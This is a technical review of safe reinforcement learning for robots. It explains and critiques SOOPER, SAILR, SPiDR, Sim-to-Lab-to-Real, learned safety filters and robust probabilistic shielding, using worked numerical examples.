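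### Where the pessimistic estimate comes from

SOOPER learns a world model that attaches a margin of error, σ, to each prediction. Many different models of the floor are consistent with the data so far. The safest estimate would use whichever of them makes the prior's future cost highest, but searching through all of them is impractical. SOOPER instead follows the model's central prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

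Q(s, a) = E[(c₀ + λσ₀) + γ(c₁ + λσ₁) + γ²(c₂ + λσ₂) + …]

The first action is a, and the prior chooses all the later ones. With λ = 10 and an uncertainty of 0.01 at each of 25 steps, the uncertainty penalty is 2.5, which equals the allowance at step 31 in the table. CARL also uses uncertainty as a warning, but to change how the planner ranks plans, while SOOPER uses it to determine whether the prior takes control of the robot.

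Wendl and colleagues prove that this estimate is never below the worst case if λ is large enough:

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ_noise

C is an upper bound on the cost per step, n is the number of measurements that describe a state, β scales the margin of error, and σ_noise is the size of the random disturbances. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 9, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, λ is 7,920. An uncertainty of 0.001 per step would use up a budget of 10 in two steps, so the prior policy would choose nearly every action. In the experiments, λ is a setting to tune. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, higher values kept the cost within the limit more reliably, and lower values earned more reward.

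### Training where episodes end at a takeover

The learner trains on imagined episodes in the world model, where it can exceed the budget without harm. An imagined episode ends where the prior would take over on the real robot. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the prior would collect from there.

On one route, the robot might earn 5 points before it triggers a takeover and the prior would earn another 6, making the route worth 11. The learner switches to a slightly wider path if that path earns 15 without a takeover, but it is right to let the prior finish if the only alternative earns 9. Because the cost no longer appears in the learner's objective, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training, without the multiplier that Marvel has to control carefully.

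Because the final reward is pessimistic, a policy's score in this altered task is also a lower bound on the reward the robot would earn by running that policy with the prior as backup, provided the dynamics are the same in both. Improving the score therefore raises the reward the robot is sure to get.

When the researchers removed the early endings, the learner had no signal that its plans would trigger the prior, and it kept proposing unsafe behaviour in the pole task and a simulated car race. With the endings in place, the prior took over less often as training went on.

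### Why more policies become usable

At first the model is uncertain nearly everywhere, so the check rejects many safe routes, possibly including the best one. If the uncertainty at step 31 in the table were half as large, the allowance would be 1.25 instead of 2.5, the total would be 9.75, and the same action would pass. More data can reduce the uncertainty and so enlarge the set of policies the robot may use under the same budget.

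A learner interested only in reward might never collect those data. It could settle on an allowed route worth 12 points and stay away from the strip, although a route across it would be worth 20. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty to the learner's reward:

reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) · σ

One part of the weight encourages the learner to look for better rewards within the routes it may already use, and the other encourages it to make more routes usable. The bonus attracts the learner to the same unfamiliar places that the budget check penalises, so the robot drives towards them, hands over to the prior policy when the total reaches the budget, and records what happens before and after the handover. The data from after the handover are also useful because the check depends on the safety cost the prior policy would incur.

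Some earlier methods with proofs first explore without regard to the task until the safe set has grown, and only then pursue the reward. The robot may perform arbitrarily badly during the first phase. SOOPER explores and pursues the reward in every episode.

The bonus needs tuning. On the pole task, a small bonus left the learner stuck with too few usable policies, while a large one kept it exploring, which lowered its reward.

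### The safety theorem

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. It has four main assumptions:

- **A safe prior.** From the usual starting states, the prior meets the budget under every model that is plausible before online learning begins.
- **Calibrated uncertainty.** The true dynamics always lie within the model's margins of error. The whole theorem fails with probability δ because this can fail.
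- **Smooth dynamics.** Small changes in state or action have limited effects on the next state, the reward and the cost, and the designer knows the limits. The dynamics must also belong to a class of functions that a kernel model, such as a Gaussian process, can learn from limited data.
- **Simple noise.** Random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution.

The proof is by induction over the steps of an episode. By assumption, following the prior from the start keeps the expected total cost below d. When an action of the learner passes the check, the cost so far plus the worst-case cost of taking that action and then following the prior is below d. Switching to the prior at the next step would therefore still keep the total cost below d on average, and the same argument applies at every later step. The proof also assumes that the prior stays in control for the rest of the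 episode once it has taken over, although the published pseudocode repeats the check at every step.

A check on the average cost can pass before every drive and still let the expected total exceed the budget, because it counts the cost so far but not the risks already taken. Suppose that each drive along the edge of the stairs has a 9% chance of a fall, and a fall costs 100. The model predicts this risk exactly, and the prior would keep away from the edge at no cost. The first drive has an expected cost of 9, which is within the budget of 10, so it passes. If the robot does not fall, its cost so far is still zero, so the next drive also passes, and so on. Over ten drives, the chance of a fall is 61% and the expected cost is 61, about six times the budget.

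The proof correctly bounds the expected cost of handing over at any step chosen in advance. But the robot hands over when something has just gone wrong, so the average over all possible next states no longer describes the states in which the prior takes over. The problem disappears if each action has only one possible result, and it should be small if disturbances barely affect future cost. It can be large for a robot with rare, high-cost accidents, as the example shows.

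SOOPER could close the gap by tracking cost differently. It would start with the prior's expected cost for the whole episode and, for each action the learner takes, add the expected increase in cost compared with using the prior immediately. The first drive along the edge would add 9. The second would bring the total to 18, so the prior would take over, whether or not the first drive had ended well.

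Even where the guarantee holds, it limits only an expected total, so it does not keep the robot out of any particular state. With a budget of 10, a robot could take ten separate steps in the forbidden strip. Wendl and colleagues say that limiting the probability of entering particular states is an open problem. They also assume that a person or a machine can reset the robot after each episode.

### SAILR: comparing each action with the backup

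An earlier method already compares the learner's actions with a backup in this way. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, call it SAILR. Its backup policy μ takes over when

Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

Q(s, a) is the estimated risk of taking action a and then following the backup, and Q(s, μ) is the risk of following the backup from the start. The difference is how much risk the proposed action adds.

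This rule matters most where the backup is of little use. If the robot is already sliding towards the stairs, braking might carry a risk of 0.60 and steering away a risk of 0.62. Both exceed a fixed threshold of 0.1, so under that threshold the robot gets the backup's action whatever the learner proposes. With η = 0.05, SAILR lets the learner steer, because steering adds only 0.02 to the risk. Wagener and colleagues criticise SQRL, Conservative Safety Critics and Recovery RL for being too cautious in such states. SAILR's backup has to be safe only from the starting states.

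Adding up the extra risks gives SAILR's safety bound. For an exact critic, the risk of the learner and the backup acting together is at most:

risk of the backup alone + η/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 permits up to 0.1 of additional risk. At a threshold of 0.01, the additional risk can reach 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The threshold must therefore be far smaller than the risk the designer will accept over a whole episode.

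SAILR also ends training episodes when the backup takes over. In the learner's task, the robot then enters a state it can never leave and receives a reward of −1. Since at least one action in every state passes the check, the best policy in this altered task never triggers the backup. SAILR can therefore remove the backup after training, whereas SOOPER keeps its prior in place. Removing the backup is useful if it relies on a person or a powerful computer available only in the laboratory.

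However, the guarantee for the policy without its backup is only useful if the learner is nearly optimal. If the learner falls ε points short of the best score in the altered task, the bound on its risk rises by ε. Rewards in the analysis lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 a perfect score can be as high as 100. To keep the added risk below 10%, the learner has to come within 0.1 points of the best score.

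A fixed penalty has a cost in reward as well. SAILR may fall short of the best safe policy by up to

2P/(1 − γ) + ε

where P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger the backup. With γ = 0.99 and P = 0.1, the first term is 20 points out of a possible 100. Wagener and colleagues suggest refining the backup's risk estimates with new data to reduce P. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR has no conditions under which P actually vanishes. Their exploration bonus and their second theorem are meant to supply this missing part.

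In tests on simulated robots, SAILR used the standard algorithm PPO and had only a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as the methods it was compared with. Its final policies performed competitively without the backup.

### How much reward the caution costs

SOOPER's second theorem concerns *regret*, the reward lost by not using the best safe policy from the beginning. If the best policy earns 20 points per episode and the robot earns 12, 15 and 19 in its first three episodes, its cumulative regret is 8 + 5 + 1 = 14. After N episodes, the theorem bounds cumulative regret by a constant times:

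Γ^(7/2) · √N

Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If Γ did not grow, regret could rise from 1,000 points after 100 episodes to 10,000 points after 10,000 episodes. The average loss per episode would then fall from 10 points to 1, and eventually towards zero.

The robot loses reward when uncertainty makes the check interrupt a safe policy, and when the learner has not yet found the best policy in the altered task. Wendl and colleagues show that the model's uncertainty along the routes the robot drives sets an upper bound on both losses. Driving those routes reduces the uncertainty, so the losses shrink.

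Γ grows with the number of episodes N, and the average loss is guaranteed to vanish only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7). It does so for very smooth dynamics, but the stated assumptions also allow rougher dynamics for which Γ grows too fast.

The constant is also large. The robot may have to learn about the best policy's actions while the prior is in control, so the proof requires the prior to choose its actions with some randomness. The less random the prior is, the longer this learning could take. For a car with two controls that each range from −1 to 1, and a prior with a spread of 0.5 around its preferred action, one factor in the bound is at least 3.5 million. The theorem supports the claim that SOOPER keeps improving, but it doesn't help predict how many episodes a real car needs.

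It also requires that the prior never incur more future cost than the best safe policy would from the same state. A prior that loses control near the stairs breaks this condition. If the best route passes a point from which another policy could continue safely but the prior could not, the check would block that route however much data the robot collects. The prior's behaviour in places it would never visit by itself can therefore matter as much as its behaviour on its usual route. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that when the condition fails, SOOPER converges to the best policy that the prior can back up, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

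### From the theorem to neural networks

The practical version of SOOPER replaces the kernel model with an ensemble of neural networks and takes the spread of their predictions as σ. The networks also learn the reward and the cost, which the main proofs treat as known. An appendix extends the proofs to this case by adding the uncertainty about cost to the predicted cost.

This change removes the basis for calibrated uncertainty. In a kernel model, the margin of error follows from the assumptions about smoothness, but the spread of an ensemble's predictions has no such guarantee. In Cao and Bansal's car simulation, the networks agreed on a wrong prediction until the crash. Wendl and colleagues report that the ensemble's estimates were reliable in practice, and mention methods for recalibrating them. But those methods need data, and the robot has none of its own when the first online episodes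 begin, so safety in those episodes depends mostly on the prior policy.

### SPiDR: a safe prior from simulation

For most of the simulated experiments, the prior came from SPiDR, which adds the disagreement among randomised simulators to the cost. The reasoning behind it starts with a bound by As and colleagues:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · (average error of the simulated next state)

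L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. With γ = 0.99, L = 5 and an average error of 0.01, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by almost 5. A policy that uses 8 units of a budget of 10 in the simulator could then use almost 13 on the real robot.

Measuring the error requires the real robot, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators instead. At each training step, one simulator moves the robot forward, while several others start from the same state and predict the result of the same action. If four of them predict speeds of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 metres per second after braking, the variance is 0.05. With a weight of 10, SPiDR adds 0.5 to the cost of that step. The policy learns to avoid manoeuvres whose results depend on details that differ between the simulators.

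In the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of predictions per step, eight were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 barely slowed training. The caution did not always reduce performance, and on the real race car SPiDR's slower policies earned more reward than those from ordinary randomised training, which often overshot the target. On the four-legged robot, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while RAMU, an earlier robust method used with its default settings, completed only 12%.

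SPiDR stops learning once the policy leaves the simulator. If the simulators give different predictions for a fast turn that is safe in reality, the robot never learns that the turn is safe. In the SPiDR paper, As and colleagues suggested combining the method with safe online exploration as a next step. SOOPER, whose team includes several of the same researchers, does this.

### Five simulated tasks, images and recorded data

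The first experiments covered five simulated tasks in which the dynamics changed between the prior's training and online learning. In some tasks the researchers varied pole length, friction or motor strength. In the car race they changed the equations, training the prior in a simulator that ignores the interaction between tyres and ground and then running it in one that includes this interaction.

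All methods started from the same prior policy. The comparison included SAILR and two standard CMDP algorithms that a practitioner might use to fine-tune such a policy, CRPO and a primal-dual method. The researchers recorded the highest average cost at any point in training, so safe behavior later in training could not offset unsafe behavior early on. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so.

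This measure is still an average over 128 episodes, but it is stricter than the theorem in one respect, because it counts later costs in full while the theorem discounts them.

In a sixth test, the learner had to swing up a pole using only camera images. SOOPER learned its world model on a compressed version of the last three images, produced by a network trained with the prior. SOOPER stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible reward.

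SOOPER also worked with a prior policy trained offline. The researchers recorded 2 million transitions from PointGoal1, the navigation task that FOSP also used, and trained a cautious policy on them with a method that penalises uncertain predictions. Starting from this policy, SOOPER earned more reward than all the other methods and stayed within the cost limit throughout, without the early spike in cost that Marvel can have.

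Another experiment separated two uses of the prior, as a backup and as a starting point. On PointGoal1, the researchers halved the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. A learner that began from scratch failed to solve the task within 200 episodes, even with a good prior as its backup. A learner that began as a copy of the prior but used simple braking as its backup was safe but improved slowly. SOOPER used the prior for both purposes and learned fastest.

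Two further tests examined weaknesses in the assumptions. Three priors with different levels of caution all led to safe learning and a similar final reward on PointGoal2. SOOPER also remained safe when the researchers added random noise of up to 0.25 to each action, on a scale from −1 to 1. The theorem does not cover this noise, and none of the priors had been trained with it. A sufficiently cautious prior evidently leaves room for some errors in the model, although the test included only small, frequent disturbances and no rare, severe events such as a fall down the stairs.

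### A race car that learns on the track

The physical test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them or leaving a rectangular area. Delays in the motors and in the cameras that track the car made its movements harder to predict. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and all further learning took place on the track.

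Across five training runs, the average reward rose to roughly twice that of the prior policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget in every episode.

The car could touch a tyre and still stay within the budget. The cost of a contact is the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre at twice the speed quadruples the cost, and a gentle touch adds almost nothing. This is a sensible way to measure damage to a toy car, but it would be a poor one if the obstacles were people.

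In the second version, the prior learned from 25,000 transitions recorded in roughly ten minutes of driving the real car. SOOPER again improved the reward to a nearly optimal level and kept the average cost within the budget in five runs. This version still relied on the simulator, because a policy trained there drove the car during the recording. That policy collected real data without the random driving or staged collisions that Recovery RL needs for its critic. For a machine without a good simulator, someone would have to collect the first data safely in another way, for example by steering the machine by hand.

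## Sim-to-Lab-to-Real: a backup policy trained in simulation serves as the shield

SOOPER's proof depends on assumptions about how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. An earlier method instead tests the robot in many sample rooms and uses the results to calculate how often it should succeed in new ones. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) used this method to train a four-legged robot to cross furnished rooms guided by camera images, with a backup policy trained in simulation as the shield.

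Training and use have three stages:

1. In simulation, where collisions do no harm, a task policy learns to reach a target while a backup policy learns to stay clear of obstacles.
2. In the laboratory, a controlled setting closer to the final one, the robot adapts to the kind of room it will work in. Collisions now matter, so the shield checks every action.
3. In deployment, the robot enters real rooms that it has not seen before.

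The laboratory stage imitates the way companies test cars on closed tracks. But in the experiments, the laboratory was also a simulation, because the method needs hundreds of rooms.

Both policies learn together from the same recorded steps. At first, the backup policy chooses many or all of the actions and the shield is off. Gradually, the task policy takes over and the shield is active more often. When Hsu and colleagues kept the shield on from the start, violations fell by about half, but the robot explored too little and did worse in new rooms. As in Recovery RL, the task policy learns from the action it proposed.

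### A critic that estimates the closest approach

SQRL's critic learns from a cost of 0 or 1, so a run that passes one centimetre from an obstacle looks perfectly safe. The *reachability critic* in Sim-to-Lab-to-Real learns from a safety margin g(s), which is negative in safe states and zero or above in failures. For the staircase robot, g could be minus the distance to the top step in metres. The critic estimates the highest value that g will reach if the robot takes action a and then behaves as safely as possible:

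Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · max{g(s), min Q(s′, a′)}

The minimum is over the possible next actions a′. When γ is close to 1, Q is roughly the larger of the present margin and the best the robot can still achieve later. One close approach therefore determines the value, however many safe steps come before and after it.

Suppose the robot drives towards the stairs, passes within 10 centimetres of them and stops half a metre away. The table is based on the assumption that, after each step, the robot took the safest actions available.

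| Distance from the stairs | g | Discounted risk, as in SQRL | Reachability value, γ = 0.8 | Reachability value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | −0.60 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| 40 cm | −0.40 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| 10 cm | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 50 cm, stopped | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The risk critic's training signal from this run shows only that the run was safe, while the reachability critic's signal also shows how small the margin was, at about 10 centimetres.

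If the robot had instead ended up 10 centimetres past the edge, the reachability values at the first three positions would be about 0.09, 0.09 and 0.10 with γ = 0.99, which all predict a failure. With γ = 0.8 they would be −0.15, −0.03 and 0.06, so the critic would predict the fall only at the third position, just before it happens. Discounting shortens the warning here too, which is a reason to raise γ during training. Hsu and colleagues start at 0.8 and end at 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task.

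The idea comes from *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a control theory method for calculating the states from which a system can still avoid failure. The exact calculation usually divides the possible states into a grid, which quickly becomes too large as the number of dimensions grows. At 100 points per dimension, a six-dimensional system needs a trillion points. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about six dimensions. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, showed how reinforcement learning can approximate the answer for larger systems. Hsu and colleagues applied this approach directly to camera images.

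*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* also argues that reachability encodes safety exactly, whereas a sum of penalties does not. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weakens the general version of this argument by proving that a suitably chosen cost, summed over time, can also identify the states from which a system reaches a given set. The reachability critic's practical advantage is probably its graded signal, which lets it learn from near misses. But it needs that signal at every training step. A simulator can easily measure the distance to a wall, but the margin before a glass breaks is much harder to define.

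### When the backup policy takes over

The shield uses Recovery RL's switching rule but replaces discounted risk with the reachability value. The backup policy takes over when the estimated value for the proposed action is above a threshold v. Unlike a threshold on discounted risk, v has a physical meaning. With distances in metres, v = −0.10 requires a predicted clearance of at least 10 centimetres. At v = −0.15, the shield would replace the robot's first action in the table, because its estimated value of −0.11 is above the threshold.

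More clearance did not always raise the success rate. In simulated rooms with realistic layouts, the robot succeeded in 67.8% of trials at a threshold of −0.05, 78.6% at −0.10 and 76.2% at −0.15, the setting with the most clearance. In one run at −0.15, the backup policy steered the robot away from its target and towards a wall, then could not get it clear. The policy could turn the robot but not stop it, because its slowest forward speed was 0.2 metres per second.

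### Learning many routes and choosing among them

A single policy can fit its training rooms too closely. If it always passes furniture on the left, it may fail in a room where the left side is blocked. Hsu and colleagues therefore train one network to behave in many different ways. At the start of each episode, they draw a list of 20 or 30 random numbers, z, which stays fixed for the episode and is fed to the task policy along with the camera images.

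The policy could simply ignore z, so it earns a bonus for behaviour that reveals which numbers it received:

reward + β · [log q(z | o) − log p(z)]

Here p(z) is the probability density of z before the episode, and q(z | o) is a second network's estimate of that density given the observation o. If the observation doubles the estimated density of the true z, then with β = 2 the bonus is 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4. The bonus is larger when different values of z lead the robot to recognisably different places, such as opposite sides of a table.

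Laboratory fine-tuning freezes both policies and changes only the distribution from which z is drawn. If routes that swing wide work best in the laboratory rooms, the values of z that produce them become more likely. Since z has 30 numbers, fine-tuning adjusts only 30 averages and 30 spreads. Keeping the policies frozen limits how far the behaviour can drift, but it also means that fine-tuning cannot correct errors in the shield.

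Without the bonus for varied behaviour, the robot had the fewest violations in the laboratory but failed most often in new rooms, because nearly all values of z produced the same route. In the furnished rooms, methods with varied behaviour but no shield did worse than the corresponding single policies, possibly because frequent collisions disrupted their training.

### What the certificate promises

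After fine-tuning, Hsu and colleagues calculate a lower limit on how often the robot will succeed in new rooms. They use a *PAC-Bayes bound*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) had adapted such bounds to robot policies. In its basic form, the bound is:

success in new rooms ≥ success in laboratory rooms − √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

N is the number of laboratory rooms, and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong because those rooms were unrepresentative. KL measures how far fine-tuning has moved the distribution of z from its starting point. A larger change weakens the bound more because fine-tuning may have fitted the robot to quirks of those particular rooms.

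Suppose z has 30 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 2, and fine-tuning shifts every average by 1. KL is then 3.75. With 1,000 rooms and δ = 0.01, the deduction is 7.9 percentage points, so a robot that succeeds in 80% of laboratory trials has a certified success rate of about 72%. With 100 rooms, the deduction is 23.8 points and the certified rate is about 56%. If fine-tuning shifts every average by 4, KL rises to 60, and the deduction is 18.5 points even with 1,000 rooms.

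The bound requires the laboratory rooms to be independent random samples from the same distribution as the new rooms, so a certificate obtained in offices does not cover a warehouse, or the same offices after someone installs glass doors. The bound does not require an accurate simulator, a correct critic or any description of the rooms.

The certified rate is also an average over rooms. A robot with a 70% success rate might succeed 70% of the time in every room, or always succeed in 70% of rooms and always fail in the others. The owner of a particular room can't tell from the certificate which case applies.

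To calculate the bound, Hsu and colleagues ran 1,000 samples of z in each laboratory room, or a million trials for 1,000 rooms. On a physical robot, trials of up to 20 seconds each would take up to 231 days of continuous running. At the collision rate later measured in realistic rooms, the robot would collide about 200,000 times. Using fewer samples per room would reduce the testing but loosen the bound. Hsu and colleagues suggest that companies with test warehouses or large fleets could run the laboratory stage on physical robots.

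### Results in simulated rooms

The experiments used plain rooms two metres wide, with boxes and cylinders as obstacles, and larger rooms with realistic furniture. The table shows how often the robot reached its target without a collision. The method without a shield also used varied behaviour and PAC-Bayes fine-tuning. All the results are for 1,000 laboratory rooms, and the measured rates come from rooms the robot had not seen.

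| Laboratory setting | With shield: certified | With shield: measured | No shield: certified | No shield: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rooms | 87.6% | 94.5% | 73.5% | 88.6% |
| Plain rooms, faster robot | 82.0% | 88.0% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| Plain rooms, robot must arrive at a set angle | 75.7% | 85.1% | 46.8% | 59.0% |
| Crowded furnished rooms | 62.3% | 70.3% | 25.4% | 32.7% |
| Realistic furnished rooms | 70.1% | 78.6% | 29.7% | 36.6% |

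The measured success rate was above the certified bound in every setting, as it should be. The shield helped most in the furnished rooms, where the measured rate rose from 36.6% to 78.6% and the bound rose from 29.7% to 70.1%. Hsu and colleagues describe the rise from 36.6% to 78.6% as an improvement in the bound in their text, but their results table lists these figures as measured rates.

SQRL was a stronger competitor. In the realistic rooms, it succeeded in 71.2% of trials and collided in 28.7%, while Sim-to-Lab-to-Real collided in 20.6%. This difference doesn't measure the effect of the critic alone, because SQRL also lacked the varied behaviour. Variety made some of the difference, since a version with the reachability shield but only one behaviour failed more often in new rooms than the full method.

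During laboratory training, Sim-to-Lab-to-Real had 4% to 77% fewer violations than the earlier safe methods, depending on the setting, with 23% fewer in the realistic rooms. Hsu and colleagues attribute the reduction to the method's critic, which marked a thicker unsafe zone around obstacles than the risk critics did and so gave the robot more room to turn away.

Both training stages improved the results in the plain rooms. A version with one behaviour had 11 to 65% more violations in the laboratory when it was not pretrained in simulation. Skipping the laboratory stage increased unsuccessful trials in new rooms by 8 to 16%.

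### Thirty trials in a real building

Hsu and colleagues then tested a four-legged robot at ten places in a Princeton University building, with three trials per place.

| Method | Reached the target | Collided | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| SQRL | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Varied behaviour, no shield | 13 | 17 | 0 |

The three unfinished trials all happened at the same place, where the backup policy kept turning the robot away from the centre of the room. With a threshold of −0.05 instead of −0.10, the robot reached the target there.

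The success rate of 76.7% is above the certified 70.1%, which Hsu and colleagues present as validation of the guarantee, but this evidence is weak, though encouraging. Even if the trials were independent, 23 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 90%. The researchers also chose the ten places for their similarity to the simulated rooms, whereas the theorem requires random samples from the same distribution. Strictly, the certificate covers only new simulated rooms. The robot clearly did better with the shield than without one, but Sim-to-Lab-to-Real's advantage over SQRL could be due to chance.

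### Whether a learned critic makes a shield

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shielding as a method that "ensures provable safety". The shield in Sim-to-Lab-to-Real does not meet that standard, because nobody has proved its critic correct. In the realistic simulated rooms, one trial in five ended in a collision even though the shield checked every action.

Hsu and colleagues use "shield" to mean the switching rule, under which the backup policy intervenes only when the critic predicts an unavoidable violation. They acknowledge that the backup policy can fail in tight spaces. Their guarantee covers the whole robot, including the critic's mistakes, because every obstacle the critic misses in the laboratory lowers the certified rate. The guarantee therefore remains valid even with a poor critic, although the certified rate is low.

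This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the critic can be wrong, but it does not justify the paper's claim that the method enforces "hard safety constraints". A hard constraint permits no violations, and the certificate for the realistic rooms allows collisions in up to 29% of trials. The backup policy serves as a shield, but anyone relying on it also needs to know the certified failure rate.

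Two of the same researchers described a stricter arrangement a year earlier in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021). It treats a learned policy as an "untrusted oracle", and a supervisor checks the policy's proposals against a model of the system. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) reviews a related scheme in which the supervisor simulates the backup policy from the next state and lets the task policy act only if it finds a safe path. Such checks can support a proof, but they need a model of the surroundings, which a robot with one camera does not have when it enters an unfamiliar room.

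Even a calculated reachability value is only as reliable as its assumptions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports occasional collisions in tests before the hardware trials, when the system violated the planner's assumptions. In the hardware trials, the planner completed an obstacle course on a four-legged robot without collisions in two runs, each with a different walking controller.

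### Later learned filters

Recent work mostly calls these components *safety filters*, a term that implies a weaker guarantee than "shield". Much of this work tries to make one filter useful in more situations. A filter for a walking robot normally depends on how that robot's controller makes it move. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024) trained a network on safety solutions for many controllers and conditions. The network adapts its estimates using the robot's recent observations, so the filter does not need retraining for each controller. *CrossSafe* (2026) aims to share filters between different robot bodies, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) aims to let people specify the hazard in words.

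Other researchers have changed how the filter intervenes. A sudden switch to the backup policy can be a problem for a robot hand turning an object, because the hand has to keep its grip. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) compares such switching with a filter that makes the smallest correction needed for safety and can be adjusted to intervene more or less strongly near the boundary. Like SQRL's mask, the filter is also active while the researchers collect its training data.

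## Shields computed from data: what a proof adds and what it needs

The shield in Sim-to-Lab-to-Real relies on a critic that nobody has proved correct. Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves properties of systems mathematically, instead compute a shield from a model of the environment. If the model is correct, the shield's risk estimates are too. Most robots have no such model, so recent methods estimate one from data and try to account for its errors.

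### Calculating a shield from a known model

Suppose the staircase robot can be in four states: in the hall, at the edge of the stairs, at the door, or at the bottom of the stairs after a fall. Reaching the door or falling ends the episode. The robot has two actions in the hall and two at the edge:

- **Detour (hall).** The robot reaches the door 90% of the time and drifts to the edge 10% of the time.
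- **Short cut (hall).** The robot always arrives at the edge.
- **Creep (edge).** The robot reaches the door 95% of the time and falls 5% of the time.
- **Rush (edge).** The robot reaches the door 80% of the time and falls 20% of the time.

The shield needs the lowest probability of a fall that the robot can still achieve after each action:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · lowest(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

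lowest(s) = the smallest risk(s, a) among the actions available in s

The value of lowest(s) is 1 after a fall and 0 at the door. At the edge, creeping has a risk of 5% and rushing 20%, so the lowest achievable risk there is 5%. The short cut leads to the edge, so its risk is also 5%. The detour has a risk of 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. With a threshold of 10%, the shield blocks only rushing.

SQRL's critic estimates the risk of what the agent's policy will do next, whereas this calculation assumes the safest possible behaviour after the action. The shield therefore allows the short cut even if the robot's current policy would rush once it reached the edge, because the shield would block the rushing then.

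Early shields blocked every action that could lead to harm. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this is often too cautious, which is why *probabilistic* shields accept a small risk. Programs called probabilistic model checkers can calculate this risk for many thousands of states.

### Replacing the probabilities with intervals

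If the robot's designers do not know these probabilities, they can estimate them by counting. If the robot crept along the edge 100 times and fell 5 times, the estimate is 5%, but the true figure could easily be higher. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put a margin of error around each estimate:

η = √(ln(2/δ_T) / 2n)

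Here n is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state, and δ_T is the accepted chance that one interval misses the true value. With a total error chance of 10%, split equally among the six uncertain probabilities in the example, η is 15.5 percentage points for n = 100 and 4.9 for n = 1,000.

The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. A robust shield uses the probabilities within these ranges that make the risk highest. The table assumes that the estimates happen to equal the true probabilities.

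| Action | True risk | Worst case, 100 observations | Worst case, 1,000 observations | Best case, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.5% | 5.2% | 1.5% | almost 0 |
| Short cut | 5% | 20.5% | 9.9% | almost 0 |
| Creep | 5% | 20.5% | 9.9% | almost 0 |
| Rush | 20% | 35.5% | 24.9% | 4.5% |

With 100 observations of each action, a robust shield with a 10% threshold also blocks the short cut. If the robot drifts to the edge during the detour, both actions there carry a risk above the threshold. In such a state, Galesloot and colleagues allow the action with the lowest worst-case risk and any others within a small margin κ of it, so the robot creeps. With 1,000 observations, the shield blocks only rushing, as it would if it were computed from the true probabilities.

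The intervals cover errors in the probabilities but not in the list of possible transitions. The designer must supply this list, along with the unsafe states and the target states. If the list omits a slip from the hall straight down the stairs, the shield treats that slip as impossible, however much data it has.

### Shielding a policy learned offline

Galesloot and colleagues use the shield to restrict what an agent can learn from a fixed dataset. They combine it with SPIBB, a method for improving on the *baseline policy* that collected the data. SPIBB keeps the baseline's probabilities for actions that are rare in the data and optimises only those that occur often enough, which in most of the experiments meant more than three times.

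Copying is risky if the baseline is unsafe. Suppose the data contain 1,000 observations of creeping at the edge and three of rushing. SPIBB would rush as often as the baseline did, about 0.3% of the time. The shielded version first removes the blocked actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. Creeping passes the 10% threshold, as in the table. Three observations are too few to rule out a very high risk for rushing, so the shield blocks it and the policy always creeps. If the data contained one observation of each action, the worst-case risk would be 100% for both, and the κ rule would allow both.

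Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield allows leaves the robot a way to reach the target with a risk no higher than the threshold θ. It assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold, so it does not cover states where the shield has to use the κ rule.

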